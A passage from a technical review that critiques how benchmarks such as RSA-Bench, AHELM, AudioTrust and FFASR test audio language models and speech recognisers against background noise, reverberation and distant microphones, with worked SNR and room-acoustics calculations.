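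Still, one sound in a mixture can cause most of the interference. *Effect of relative masker levels on speech recognition in two-talker maskers* reports that when two voices compete with a target voice, the one more similar to the target largely determines how much they interfere. If a model confuses children's voices with the user's, those voices could interfere more than the birds, the stream and the footsteps combined.

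A direct test would be to add each outdoor sound to the speech alone at the same SNR, then remove one sound at a time from the four-sound mixture, raising the other three by about 1.2 dB to keep the total noise energy constant. If scores recovered only when the sound of the children was removed, that would be good evidence for the explanation. The existing results may already provide a partial answer, because each K = 1 mixture has a single sound. If the researchers recorded which clip they used, they could sort those scores by sound.

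The benchmark also has no white-noise control, although Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier tests for relying on white noise. They therefore can't show how much more harm their scenes do than white noise at the same level. The scenes may not do more harm at all, since white noise did more than environmental recordings in *TELEVAL*. Adding white noise at 0, −3.0, −4.8 and −6.0 dB would show how much performance falls when only the noise level changes.

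### Loops, clipping and speech recorded in quiet

A five-second clip looped behind a fifteen-second question plays three times. The repetition is unlikely to matter for rain, but a dog that barks identically every five seconds sounds unnatural, and there can be a click where the clip's end meets its beginning. If all the clips are the same length, they restart together, so even a background of four sounds repeats exactly.

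Every clip in *RSA-Bench* also starts from its first sample, so a bark at the start of a recording always covers the first words of the speech. The noise function in *speech augmentation*, from the open-source speech toolkit SpeechBrain, avoids this by starting at a random point in the noise unless the user chooses one.

Clipping gets worse as K rises. With matched energies, speech plus four sounds has five times the energy of the speech alone, which makes the mixture 7 dB louder, so more of its peaks exceed the limit. Short, sharp sounds are especially likely to clip. Suppose a clock's ticks take up 5% of a clip and the rest is silent. To match speech with an RMS of 0.1 over the whole clip, the ticks need an RMS of 0.1/√0.05, or about 0.45, and their peaks could easily exceed 1. While the output is stuck at the limit, the speech underneath is lost. The amount of clipping also depends on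 how loud the original speech was, so it may differ between the six datasets. SpeechBrain has an option that prevents clipping by scaling down mixtures that exceed the range.

The mixtures also differ from speech recorded in real noise. People raise their voices and articulate differently when their surroundings are loud, but the readers in LibriSpeech had no reason to. The voice and the added sounds weren't recorded in the same place, so they lack the common reflections that a microphone would pick up there. MELD consists of clips from the television comedy *Friends*, which has audience laughter on its soundtrack, so even the K = 0 condition for emotion includes some background sound.

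Adding sounds can change what counts as a reasonable answer. In one emotion item, a character speaks of marriage and the correct label is positive. The model described the tone as playful and affectionate, and cited as evidence a bird sound that the benchmark had added. The model judge gave the answer full marks. A robustness test normally assumes that the noise is irrelevant to the answer, but a listener who doesn't know the birds were added could fairly take them as part of the mood. Telling the model to judge only the voice would reduce this problem.

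### Building babble from separate voices

*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests models that turn a spoken command into a structured instruction. For example, "heat down" becomes the action "decrease" and the object "heat". Choi, Jung and colleagues varied the number of noise sources and the noise level separately. They overlapped three to seven randomly chosen segments from the speech part of MUSAN, a collection of music, speech and noise recordings, and added this babble to each command at 15, 10, 5, 2.5 and 0 dB.

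The number of voices is random at every level, so its average should be about the same at each. The decline from 15 to 0 dB then shows the effect of loudness, without the change in source count that complicates *RSA-Bench*. Grouping the results at one level by number of voices would show the effect of that number.

This all assumes that the SNR refers to the combined voices. The paper's description suggests that it does, since the researchers mix the voices first and then add the babble. But they also say that they followed the recipes in Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit, and its mixing program works differently. The program, *wav-reverberate.cc* (Ko, 2015), scales each added signal to its own SNR against the speech and then adds the signals one after another. A babble command posted to a Kaldi support forum in *Make_mfcc.sh failed* (Madar, 2019) specifies three to seven background recordings,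 with SNR options of 13, 15, 17 and 20 dB. Three voices at 13 dB each give a combined SNR of 8.2 dB, and seven give 4.5 dB.

If Choi and colleagues set the level separately for each voice, their noise was considerably louder than the stated SNR:

| Stated SNR | Total with 3 voices | Total with 5 voices | Total with 7 voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 dB | 10.2 dB | 8.0 dB | 6.5 dB |
| 5 dB | 0.2 dB | −2.0 dB | −3.5 dB |
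| 0 dB | −4.8 dB | −7.0 dB | −8.5 dB |

More voices would again mean louder noise, and sorting by number of voices would no longer isolate the effect of count.

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the smaller of the two audio language models that Choi and colleagues tested, got 76% of the commands in one smart-home dataset exactly right at a stated 2.5 dB, but only 63% at 0 dB. If a 2.5 dB change can lower accuracy by 13 points, an uncertainty of 5 to 8 dB makes it unsafe to compare these scores with results at 0 dB in another benchmark. Comparisons between systems within the study are much safer, provided that every system received the same mixtures.

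Kaldi's recipe is for training, where developers add noise at many levels to expose a system to varied conditions, and an error of a few decibels does little harm. In a test, the noise level is part of the result, so the tester should state whether it applies to each source or to their total.

Choi and colleagues also used a private set of commands recorded in the product's intended surroundings. They added the babble to these recordings after the product's audio preprocessing had been applied. In real use, the preprocessing would be applied to the speech and noise together, and it could remove some of the noise or distort the words. A test of the whole product would need to add the babble before preprocessing.

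## How noise affects different tasks

The same background noise can ruin one task and barely affect another. *RSA-Bench* shows this best, because Zhang and colleagues tested eleven models on six tasks with the same four scenes behind the speech. Adding sounds also makes the noise louder, so comparing tasks at the same number of sounds is safer than comparing results across different numbers of sounds.

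The six tasks use three scoring methods. Transcription is scored by word error rate, and arithmetic answers must be exactly right to count. For the other four tasks, a model judge compares each answer with a reference answer and awards 0 to 5 points, which the researchers report as a percentage. Partly correct answers can therefore earn points on these four tasks, but not on arithmetic.

### Six tasks in the Outdoors scene

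The table shows four of the eleven models. Each cell gives the result on clean speech, then with one outdoor sound, then with four. All figures are percentages, and higher is better except for transcription.

| Task | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen-Turbo | MERaLiON | GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (WER) | 1.7 → 5.7 → 557 | 23.8 → 28.0 → 96.4 | 2.3 → 11.6 → 76.0 | 50.0 → 64.7 → 118 |
| Speaker's gender | 95.9 → 92.5 → 88.9 | 91.6 → 91.5 → 86.4 | 85.3 → 83.0 → 76.5 | no result |
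| Speaker's emotion | 47.2 → 34.1 → 34.1 | 53.0 → 22.9 → 10.6 | 52.6 → 52.6 → 45.4 | 30.6 → 5.7 → 0.2 |
| Spoken arithmetic | 91 → 63 → 5 | 88 → 48 → 4 | 74 → 46 → 3 | 93 → 49 → 3 |
| Questions about a passage | 81.0 → 80.8 → 73.5 | 82.5 → 82.7 → 66.6 | 80.7 → 80.3 → 71.1 | 86.6 → 86.2 → 79.2 |
| Spoken instructions | 82.6 → 70.2 → 17.8 | 78.2 → 70.4 → 21.0 | 71.0 → 67.4 → 17.2 | 78.2 → 76.0 → 6.4 |

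Noise lowered arithmetic scores the most. A single sound lowered the four models' scores by 28 to 44 points, and with four sounds, no model got more than 6% of the sums right. The models also did badly on spoken instructions, but there they lost most of their score as more sounds were added after the first.

Accuracy on questions about a passage held up much better in noise. The average over all eleven models fell from 82% to 80% with one sound and to 68% with four. Gender recognition also held up, falling from 84% to 74% with four sounds across the ten models with results. But guessing between two genders would get about half right, so the ten-point drop is more serious than it looks.

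Emotion recognition declined unusually early. The average score dropped from 49% to 29% with one added sound, then only to 23% with four. MERaLiON was the exception, as its score did not fall until there were three added sounds.

A few of these results look unreliable. GPT-4o-Audio's 50% word error rate on clean speech is implausible, and the paper's list of tested models has GPT-4o-mini in its place, so it isn't certain which model produced that column. SALMONN, an older model, got none of the sums right with four sounds and had a word error rate of 509%, yet it kept 54.6 of its 58.4 points on spoken instructions. A model has to make out an instruction to follow it, so the judge may have given points for answers that had little to do with the request.

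### The same tasks in different scenes

Zhang and colleagues compared the four scenes with three sounds in each. Averaging their results over the models gives:

| Task | Clean | Classroom | Pasture | Extreme Weather | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 84% | 83% | 81% | 80% | 77% |
| Speaker's emotion | 49% | 28% | 24% | 27% | 25% |
| Spoken arithmetic | 67% | 40% | 22% | 13% | 6% |
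| Questions about a passage | 82% | 81% | 78% | 76% | 72% |
| Spoken instructions | 65% | 56% | 48% | 42% | 31% |

The scenes have the same order of difficulty on four of the tasks, from Classroom as the easiest to Outdoors as the hardest. The difference between scenes is largest in arithmetic, where models got more than six times as many sums right in Classroom as in Outdoors. Qwen3-Omni's word error rate rose from 4.8% in Classroom to 260% in Outdoors.

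Emotion recognition scores are almost the same in every scene. The lowest is in the Pasture, where models understood words fairly well, so the damage to emotion recognition seems to have little to do with how many words the noise covers.

### Does reasoning fail before perception?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can still recognise basic features of noisy speech but can no longer reason about it, which they call the "Perception-Cognition Gap". They class transcription and the recognition of gender and emotion as perception, and tasks involving arithmetic, passages and instructions as reasoning.

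Gender recognition and arithmetic fit well with the claim that perception tasks withstand noise better than reasoning tasks. The claim fails for emotion recognition, a perception task that collapsed, and for answering questions about a passage, a reasoning task that largely survived. Transcription doesn't support it either, because it broke down completely in the louder Outdoors mixtures. With two or three exceptions among six tasks, the claim doesn't hold as a general rule.

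The researchers noticed that emotion recognition was fragile, and suggest that noise easily distorts subtle vocal cues while leaving coarse ones, such as those for gender, intact. This explanation is reasonable but probably incomplete. The emotion clips come from MELD, the collection of *Friends* dialogue, where the words themselves reveal much about the emotion. *AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark of audio language models, includes three cascaded systems in which the language model receives only a transcript. They ranked first to third among 17 systems on MELD, identifying 54% to 57% of emotions correctly, while the best audio language model identified 52%.

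If a transcript is enough to do well, then noise that leaves the words audible should do limited harm. Yet adding a single classroom sound cut Qwen2-Audio's emotion score from 51.5% to 37.5%, while its word error rate rose only from 3.5% to 4.2%. (The two figures come from different recordings. The sitcom clips may be harder to transcribe than the audiobook readings that Zhang and colleagues used for word error rate.)

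Emotion recognition scores may collapse because models treat the added sounds as evidence about the speaker's mood, as one model did with the birdsong behind a marriage proposal. Models may also stop committing to an answer. The judge's instructions award zero points for replies such as "cannot decide", and GPT-4o-Audio's score of 0.2% is far below what guessing would earn. Some of the collapse could therefore come from refusals to answer rather than misheard audio. Counting the refusals separately would show whether it does.

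Transcription scores have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found two kinds of runaway transcript, one in which a model repeats a word indefinitely and one in which it talks about the recording instead of transcribing it. In an example of the second kind, the speaker asks why the lotus of the water fades, and the model explains that the lotus is a metaphor for the fleeting beauty of life. The model had clearly heard most of the sentence, but its word error rate was 229% because it didn't follow the written instruction to transcribe.

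### One lost digit or a repeated clue

Redundancy explains the difference between arithmetic and passages better than reasoning does. A sum usually states each number once, so a listener who misses a digit can't work out the right answer. A passage often repeats its main facts or surrounds them with context, so a listener who misses a fact once can still recover it from the rest.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that each word survives the noise with probability p, independently of the others. If an answer depends on m particular words, the chance of hearing all of them is

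p^m

If an answer depends on a single clue that the speaker states r times, the chance of hearing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^r

These calculations assume that a model recognizes each word with probability p, independently of the others, and they leave out any reasoning about the words. At p = 0.9, the model recognizes all six essential words of an arithmetic problem only 53% of the time, but it recognizes at least one occurrence of a clue that appears twice 99% of the time. At p = 0.7, it recognizes all six words 12% of the time, and at least one occurrence of a clue that appears three times 97% of the time.

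The model can be checked roughly against Qwen3-Omni's results in the Pasture scene, where the word error rate stays low enough to be a sensible measure of mishearing. The prediction below multiplies the clean arithmetic score of 91% by (1 − WER)^6:

| Pasture sounds | WER | Predicted arithmetic | Actual arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 79% | 86% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 66% | 64% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 46% | 44% |
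| 4 | 22.0% | 21% | 25% |

The fit is close, but the number of essential words, six, was chosen to make it close. Six is plausible because "660 minus 458" has eight words when spoken, and some of them, like "hundred", are easy to guess. The word error rates also come from audiobook readings rather than from the spoken sums. The calculation therefore shows only that mishearing alone could produce the whole decline in arithmetic.

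Memory, as well as redundancy, might explain why scores on passages stay high in noise. Some of the questions are about well-known facts, such as whose English translation of the Bible was influenced by Luther's. The model seems to receive the question as text and only the passage as audio, so it could answer these from memory even if it couldn't hear the passage. Either redundancy or memory could explain why GPT-4o-Audio scored 86.0% on passages in the Pasture scene with four sounds, almost the same as its 86.6% on clean speech, while its arithmetic score fell from 93% to 15%.

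A simple control would be to ask the same questions with silence in place of the passage. If a model scored 70% with silence, only the points above 70% in noise would show that it had understood any of the passage. Passages also have an advantage because the judge gives partial credit. Marking their answers right or wrong would make the comparison with arithmetic fairer.

### Separating mishearing from failed reasoning

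An experiment on how noise affects spoken arithmetic would need to separate errors in recognising the question from errors in calculation, and Zhang and colleagues print an example of each. Asked for 33.4 minus 32.56, a model wrote down both numbers correctly but borrowed incorrectly and answered 0.83 instead of 0.84, a mistake it might also have made on clean speech. Asked for 660 minus 458, a model misrecognised the question and began calculating the area of a circle with a radius of 6 centimetres.

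To separate these failures on a large scale, a tester could give the same questions to one language model in several forms:

- the correct transcript
- a transcript of the noisy recording
- the clean recording
- the noisy recording

The language model given the transcripts needs to be the one inside the audio language model, because otherwise one model could score higher just because it is better at arithmetic. The drop in score from the correct transcript to the noisy one measures the effect of mishearing. If the score is lower still with the noisy recording itself, noise also causes harm that the transcript doesn't capture.

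The source of the noisy transcript also matters. A separate recogniser might recognise the speech more or less accurately than the audio language model. Using the audio language model's own transcript avoids this mismatch, but the model may comment on the recording instead of transcribing it, so it would be sensible to run both versions.

The most informative test would take the sums that the model transcribed perfectly in noise and compare how often it solved them in noise and in clean speech. If the rates were equal, its reasoning would be intact and the whole loss would come from mishearing. A lower rate in noise would support the claim of Zhang and colleagues.

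Billa's comparison of audio language models with matched cascades comes closest to this design, and it included speech in babble. He also sorted the mistakes that Ultravox and its cascade shared, apparently on clean speech. When the task was to classify news topics, the transcript was correct in 81% of these cases, so the language model had chosen the wrong category. When the task was to judge the sentiment of short film reviews, 66% involved errors in the transcript, since losing one "not" can reverse the meaning. In one commonsense question, both systems turned "mountie" into "Amante", which removed the only clue to Canada, and they answered New York instead of Toronto.

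Billa's study also contains a good test of redundancy. He read off the rough text that forms inside Ultravox as it processes speech, in which only about a third of the words matched the real transcript. He then gave this text to a separate copy of the same language model:

| Task | Ultravox from audio | Language model from the rough text |
|---|---|---|
| News topic | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| Film review sentiment | 84.2% | 51.3% |
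| Commonsense questions | 66.9% | 33.1% |

News topics could still be identified from the damaged text because a single word like "football" is enough, but sentiment classification fell to chance. Deciding whether a review is favourable takes very little reasoning, so a theory that noise mainly damages reasoning would not predict this drop. A theory based on redundancy would, because it predicts that a task suffers when the remaining words no longer reveal the answer. However, the damage to the text didn't come from acoustic noise, which may destroy different words. The errors on the noisy recordings still need to be sorted in the same way.

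### What other suites measure

Few other benchmarks vary both the task and the noise. *AHELM* covers ten aspects of model behaviour, including reasoning, emotion, bias and safety, but it tests robustness only by having models transcribe LibriSpeech audiobook readings with white or environmental noise at three strengths. A high robustness rank in *AHELM* is therefore weak evidence that a model can still answer questions or recognise emotions in noise.

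Cascades took second, third and fifth place among 17 systems on this test, with word error rates between 4.6% and 5.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 3.9%, and an October 2024 version of GPT-4o Audio came last with 82.2%. The researchers conclude that dedicated speech recognisers are more robust than most audio language models, which agrees with Billa's results in babble noise.

Five of the 17 systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Whisper cascade, have the same word error rate in noise as on clean LibriSpeech, to three decimal places. The other two cascades' error rates differ by no more than 0.2 percentage points between noisy and clean speech, and one of these cascades did slightly better in noise. Even if the noise was too mild to affect strong systems much, it should have changed a few words across hundreds of recordings. Some of the noisy results may come from clean audio by mistake,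 and until somebody checks, the ranking is weak evidence about robustness.

*AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead varied the interference more than the task. It added six kinds of interference to spoken questions: deliberate attacks, changes in audio quality, background conversation, environmental sounds, several speakers and general noise. Luo and colleagues would put the deliberate attacks under adversarial robustness and the rest under environmental robustness. Each kind had 40 samples, and GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored the answers of 14 models from 0 to 10.

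The judges' scores differed on which interference was worst. GPT-4o gave its lowest average score to recordings with several speakers (5.8), while Qwen3 gave those its second-highest (7.2) and deliberate attacks its lowest (5.0). For one model, OpenS2S, the scores with several speakers were 2.3 from GPT-4o and 8.9 from Qwen3. With 40 samples and such large differences between judges, a ranking of the six kinds of interference isn't very reliable.

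Li and colleagues report that closed models were consistently more robust than open ones. Both judges rated Gemini 2.5 Pro above average in every category, but GPT-4o Audio was below average for attacks, audio quality and general noise. The main results also have no clean baseline, so a high score could mean that a model copes well with noise or just that it is good at the questions. Under the scoring guide, a model also gets zero if it fails to recognise the interference, which isn't the same as failing to answer.

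*VoiceBench*, a 2024 benchmark for voice assistants, predates these suites. It combined spoken tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety with realistic changes in the speaker, the surroundings and the wording. Its scores come from an earlier generation of models and are now mainly of historical interest.

*SEE*, by Zhang, Tian and colleagues, also covers transcription. It compares a model's output on noisy audio with its output on clean audio, rather than with the right answer. As a result, a wrong answer that noise happens to correct counts as damage, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time looks perfectly robust.

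A single average would hide most of the differences between tasks in *RSA-Bench*. In *EchoDistill* (2026), a study of training against noise, one model without that training fell from 76.6% on clean audio to 59.3% in severe noise. A loss of 17 points could mean that every task got moderately worse, or that a few failed completely while the others were fine. Someone who wants to dictate bank transfers to the model would need to know which of these happened.

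### When the other sounds are the subject

Some uses of audio models depend on the background sound. A deaf person might want to know that an alarm is ringing behind a conversation, and a factory operator might want to know which machine is making a noise. *SCENEBench* (Iyer, Wang and Koyejo, 2026) has tests for needs like these, including understanding background sounds and locating noise. Most of its recordings are artificial mixtures, checked against 20 natural recordings per task. Five leading models did well on some tasks and worse than random guessing on others.

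Harish and Abeßer (2025), in *A Three-Level Evaluation Protocol for Acoustic Scene Understanding*, tested how Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 2 perform as more sounds overlap. They used 2,000 synthetic five-second street scenes, each made from two to six sounds. The models had to name the sounds from a list of 26 types, count them, rank them by loudness and describe the scene in a caption.

Both models counted less accurately as the number of sounds increased. Qwen2.5-Omni's average error rose from 0.4 with two sounds to 3.1 with six, which suggests that it usually answered about three when there were six. A model that answers "two" or "three" regardless of the audio will be nearly right in simple scenes and far off in crowded ones, so the growing error may not mean that the model detected sounds less well.

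As the number of sounds increased from two to six, the two models' scores for naming them moved in opposite directions. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of named sounds that were present) with recall (the share of present sounds that the model named). Qwen2.5-Omni's F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.23 because it missed more of the sounds. Audio Flamingo 2's F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.25, so it appeared to do better in harder conditions.

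Chance explains most of the rise in Audio Flamingo 2's precision, from 11% in scenes with two sounds to 24% in scenes with six. A type picked at random from the 26 would be present 8% of the time in a scene with two types and 23% of the time in a scene with six, so the model did only slightly better than random picking in both cases. Harish and Abeßer interpret the higher precision as fewer invented sounds, but a model that ignored the recording would show nearly the same rise.

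The loudness rankings were also close to chance. The score runs from 0 for the worst possible order to 1 for the best, and a complete list in random order averages 0.5. Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 0.51 and Audio Flamingo 2 averaged 0.47. The researchers found almost no relation between this score and the number of sounds, as one would expect if the models couldn't rank even two. Caption quality also changed very little, but the reference captions came from a language model that was given only a list of the sounds and their levels, so an accurate caption could still match its reference poorly.

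## Simulated rooms and distant microphones

Adding noise to a close recording imitates a loud place, but not a distant talker. Speech from across a living room reaches the microphone weaker, so the same background noise covers more of it. A tester can imitate that by turning the noise up, but this doesn't reproduce reverberation, which also grows relative to the direct speech as the talker moves away. Haeb-Umbach, Heymann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition* that reflections arriving within about 50 milliseconds of the direct sound help both people and speech recognisers. Later reflections do harm, and in a typical living room they take 0.3 to 0.7 seconds to die away.

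### From dry speech to a distant recording

A simulated scene with two noise sources follows the formula

y = h_s ∗ s + h₁ ∗ n₁ + h₂ ∗ n₂ + d

where s is the dry speech, n₁ and n₂ are dry recordings of the noises, and d is the microphone's own noise. Each h is the room impulse response from one source's position to the microphone, and ∗ means convolution.

Suppose a room impulse response has only the direct sound, at strength 1, and one reflection two samples later, at strength 0.5. Dry speech with the values 1, 2, 0, 0 becomes 1, 2, 0.5, 1, so the recording contains sound in the last two samples, when the talker was silent. A real response lasting 0.6 seconds has 9,600 samples at the usual rate of 16,000 per second, so echoes fill most of the short gaps between words.

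Each sound source in a simulated room needs its own impulse response. According to *MB-RIRs* (2025), a study of synthetic room responses, most work on speech enhancement adds noise without reverberation to reverberant speech, as if only the talker were in the room. Using the same response for both would place them at the same point in space.

The effect of distance depends on the room. Brinkmann, Aspöck and colleagues (2019), in *A round robin on room acoustical simulation and auralization*, give a formula for the critical distance, at which the direct sound and the reverberation have equal energy:

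d_c ≈ 0.057 · √(V / T)

V is the volume of the room in cubic metres and T is its reverberation time in seconds. The rooms in FFASR, the benchmark of distant speech by Saini and colleagues, average 128.5 cubic metres and 0.60 seconds, which gives a critical distance of 0.83 metres. The average distance from talker to microphone is 4 metres. Direct sound weakens with distance while reverberation stays about equally loud throughout a room, so the direct sound at 4 metres is 20·log₁₀(0.83/4), or about 14 dB, below the reverberation. At 30 centimetres it would be 9 dB above. (The formula assumes a source that radiates equally in all directions. A person facing the microphone would do somewhat better.)

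Some benchmarks simulate distance much more simply. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) imitates far-field speech with a filter that removes high frequencies, and tests reverberation as a separate condition. *VocalBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows the same approach. Distant speech does lose some high frequencies, but distance also changes the balance between direct and reflected sound, which a filter leaves unchanged. A similar filter in *TELEVAL* lowered most models' scores by six points or fewer, so a good far-field score in these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model can understand someone across the room.

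Reverberation without noise makes transcription modestly worse. In *RIR-Mega-Speech*, Goswami (2026) convolved audiobook readings with simulated room impulse responses and ran the small version of Whisper on 1,500 matched pairs. The model's word error rate rose from 5.2% on the dry recordings to 7.7% on the reverberant ones. The rate was about 6% in rooms with reverberation times of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and about 10% at 1.0 to 1.2 seconds.

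On a subset of 500 reverberant recordings, adding white noise at 10 to 15 dB raised the error rate from 8% to 31%. Goswami attributes the rise to the noise, but didn't test the same noise on speech without reverberation. Some of the rise could come from combining noise with reverberation, since speech that has lost its gaps and sharp onsets may be easier to mask.

### How FFASR builds a scene

FFASR, whose leaderboard Treble Technologies (2026) launched with Hugging Face in June 2026, combines reverberation and noise in a controlled way. Seven of the paper's eight authors work for Treble, which sells the room simulator they used, and the eighth works for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They built the scenes as follows:

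1. Fifteen people, thirteen of them non-native speakers, each read 80 English sentences in an anechoic chamber, a room lined to absorb reflections. An annotator checked all 1,200 recordings and rejected 311 for slips or faults, leaving 889.
2. For each scene, a program chooses one of 14 furnished rooms, such as a living room, office or restaurant. It also chooses one or two interfering noises and the positions of the talker and the microphone.
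3. The program convolves the speech and each noise with the responses for their own positions.
4. A device model imitates a phone or smart speaker by filtering out frequencies below 70 Hz and adding faint electronic noise.
5. The program measures the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the result and labels the scene low (−2 to 6 dB), mid (8 to 12 dB) or high (14 dB and above). It discards scenes that fall between these bands, so that a small change in the simulation can't move a scene from one band to the next.

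The simulator computes each response up to 2 kHz by solving the wave equation, which accounts for sound bending around furniture and resonating between walls. Above 2 kHz it treats sound as rays, which takes far less computation but ignores those effects.

The formula for the SNR is

SNR = 10·log₁₀( Σ y_s² / Σ (y_n + d)² )

Here y_s is the speech after convolution, y_n is the sum of the convolved noises, and both sums cover only active speech. Setting the ratio before the simulation would give a different result. Take a talker 4 metres from the microphone and an equally powerful fan 1 metre away. Without reflections, the speech would arrive 12 dB weaker than the fan. In FFASR's average room, each source's total energy is proportional to 1 + (d_c/d)², where d is its distance, so the ratio is

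10·log₁₀( (1 + 0.83²/4²) / (1 + 0.83²/1²) ) = −2.1 dB

The reflections make up almost 10 dB of the difference.

Saini and colleagues list a maximum SNR of 88.9 dB, which doesn't fit their method. They set the speech to a sound level of 60 dB and the device noise to 35 to 40 dB, and they count the device noise in the SNR, so the ratio should not go far above 35 dB even with a talker 30 centimetres away. Some scenes may lack the device noise. Those scenes would still belong in the high band, which has no upper limit, but they would be easier than intended.

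The conditions share random seeds and so use the same talkers, sentences and noises, which is why Saini and colleagues attribute each difference in score to a single acoustic factor. That attribution is less certain for the three SNR bands. The program sorts finished scenes by their measured SNR, so the low band may contain talkers who are farther away as well as louder noise. Publishing the average distance in each band would show whether it does.

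The test audio is private, so models can't have learned it in training. According to Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard*, developers submit the name of a model, a moderator approves it, and the organisers run the model on the recordings.

### Error rates across the room

The results below cover the 15 leading systems of the 24 tested:

| Condition | Mean WER | Best system | Worst system | Mean WER, moving talker |
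|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the microphone | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% | not tested |
| High SNR | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| Mid SNR | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Low SNR | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% | 43.5% |

The gap between the best and worst systems grows from 1.6 points near the microphone to 28.6 points at low SNR. Much of this growth comes with the overall rise in error rates. The worst system makes 1.4 times as many errors as the best near the microphone, 2.3 times as many at high SNR and 2.0 times as many at low SNR, so in relative terms the mildest distant condition separates the systems as well as the harshest.

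The full range of results is even wider than the table shows, because the table leaves out nine systems. These include the two smallest Whisper models, whose invented text pushed their error rates above 100% at low SNR. Compressed versions of larger recognisers did about as well as the other systems on speech near the microphone but fell furthest behind in heavy noise. Large speech language models, the systems in FFASR most like the other models discussed here, lost less accuracy.

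Recordings of real meetings suggest that FFASR's simulated losses are at least plausible in size. Pind (2026), in *Beyond the Lab*, reports that an IBM researcher compared close and distant microphones on the same meeting speech and found 2.5 to 4 times as many errors with the distant ones, depending on the model. FFASR's mean error rate is 2.3 times the near-microphone rate at high SNR and 4.7 times at mid SNR, so the meeting results fall between those two bands. Pind is Treble's founder, and meetings also contain interruptions and overlapping speech, so the comparison is rough.

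### When the talker moves

A person who walks while talking changes the room response with every step. To simulate this, Saini and colleagues replace the talker's fixed response with one that changes about 16 times a second along a path, while the noise sources stay in place. They chose an interpolation method that had sounded closer to real moving sources than two alternatives did in a listening test.

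Movement raised the mean word error rate by 1.3 points at high SNR, 2.7 at mid SNR and 2.2 at low SNR. Saini and colleagues had expected the penalty to keep growing as the noise got louder. They suggest that at low SNR the noise already causes most of the errors and hides the effect of movement.

The penalty could also come partly from small differences in noise level. Movement changes the talker's distance and therefore the measured SNR, so a scene that was in the low band with a still talker may fall in another band. Mean WER changes by 21 points over the 8 dB between the middle of the low band and the middle of the mid band, or about 2.6 points per decibel. If the moving scenes in the low band were 1 dB noisier on average than the static ones, that would account for the whole penalty there. Saini and colleagues report that the distributions are closely aligned, but they don't give the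 averages, and they still treat the moving conditions as a trial version.

Real movement may be harder than this simulation. *RealMAN* (2024), a dataset of real microphone-array recordings, lists known mismatches between simulated and real rooms. These include simulating movement in separate pieces, and how strongly talkers send out sound and microphones pick it up in different directions.

### Measured and simulated versions of one office

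To check the simulator, Saini and colleagues measured 44 impulse responses in an office lab and simulated the same 44. The lab had three set-ups: bare brick walls (with a reverberation time of about 0.9 seconds), furniture (0.6 seconds) and absorbing wall panels (0.3 seconds). They then tested the recognisers on speech convolved with the measured responses and on speech convolved with the simulated ones.

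Mean word error rate was 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones. For a typical system among the leading 15, the two rates differed by 1.7 points in either direction. The 95% interval for the mean difference runs from 0.7 to 1.9 points, which suggests that the simulated office is slightly too easy, although Saini and colleagues describe the differences as roughly centred on zero.

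A bias of that size hardly matters for separating strong systems from weak ones, but it matters more for ranking systems with close scores. The difference ranged from −2.5 to 2.8 points among the 15 systems, whose scores on the measured office were only 1.8 points apart on average, so systems with adjacent ranks could easily swap places. Among the weaker systems, the difference reached 12.7 points, so their scores in a simulated room are a poor guide to their scores in the real one.

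Noise may also make the agreement look better than it is. An error rate near 28% is far above what Goswami found for reverberation alone, so both versions of the office probably contain added noise, although the paper doesn't give its level. If noise common to both versions causes most of the errors, the comparison is weaker evidence that the simulated room is accurate.

The measured version is dry speech convolved with measured responses, not a recording of people talking in the office, so the comparison tests the simulated responses but not convolution itself. Ravanelli, Svaizer and Omologo (2017) tested convolution in *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition*. Four people each read a set of sentences aloud in a flat and again in a studio. The researchers measured a response for each position in the flat and applied it to the studio speech. Their best recogniser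 had a word error rate of 12.0% on the live speech from the flat, 13.2% on the studio speech convolved with measured responses, and 15.3% with responses from the image method, a simple simulation that treats the room as an empty box.

Convolution with measured responses was therefore a good substitute for live speech, at least for that older recogniser and people who stood or sat still. Simulations of noisy public places have matched real recordings less consistently. CHiME-3 contains tablet recordings made on buses, in cafés and on streets, and simulated versions that mix clean speech with noise from the same kinds of places. In *Dereverberation of Autoregressive Envelopes for Far-field Speech Recognition* (2021), a baseline recogniser had nearly equal error rates on the real and simulated development recordings (7.8% and 8.0%), but on the evaluation recordings it made many more errors on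 real speech than on simulated speech (14.0% against 9.7%).

Treble's earlier validation supports its wave-based method. *Room-acoustic simulations as an alternative to measurements for audio-algorithm evaluation* (Götz, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) used 72 measured responses from two rooms to test two methods of removing reverberation and one of estimating a talker's distance. Results with wave-based simulation correlated with those from the measured rooms at 0.73 to 0.92, depending on the metric, compared with 0.10 to 0.77 for two ray-based simulators. But the study's wave-based simulation solved the wave equation up to 7 kHz, while FFASR switches to ray-based simulation at 2 kHz, which is below most of the energy in consonants.

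Other simulators have done less well in independent tests. Brinkmann and colleagues asked six teams to simulate several rooms from their geometry and materials, without access to the measured responses. The simulated rooms sounded mostly "plausible but not authentic", and listeners could always tell them from the measured ones. No developer of a wave-based simulator took part.

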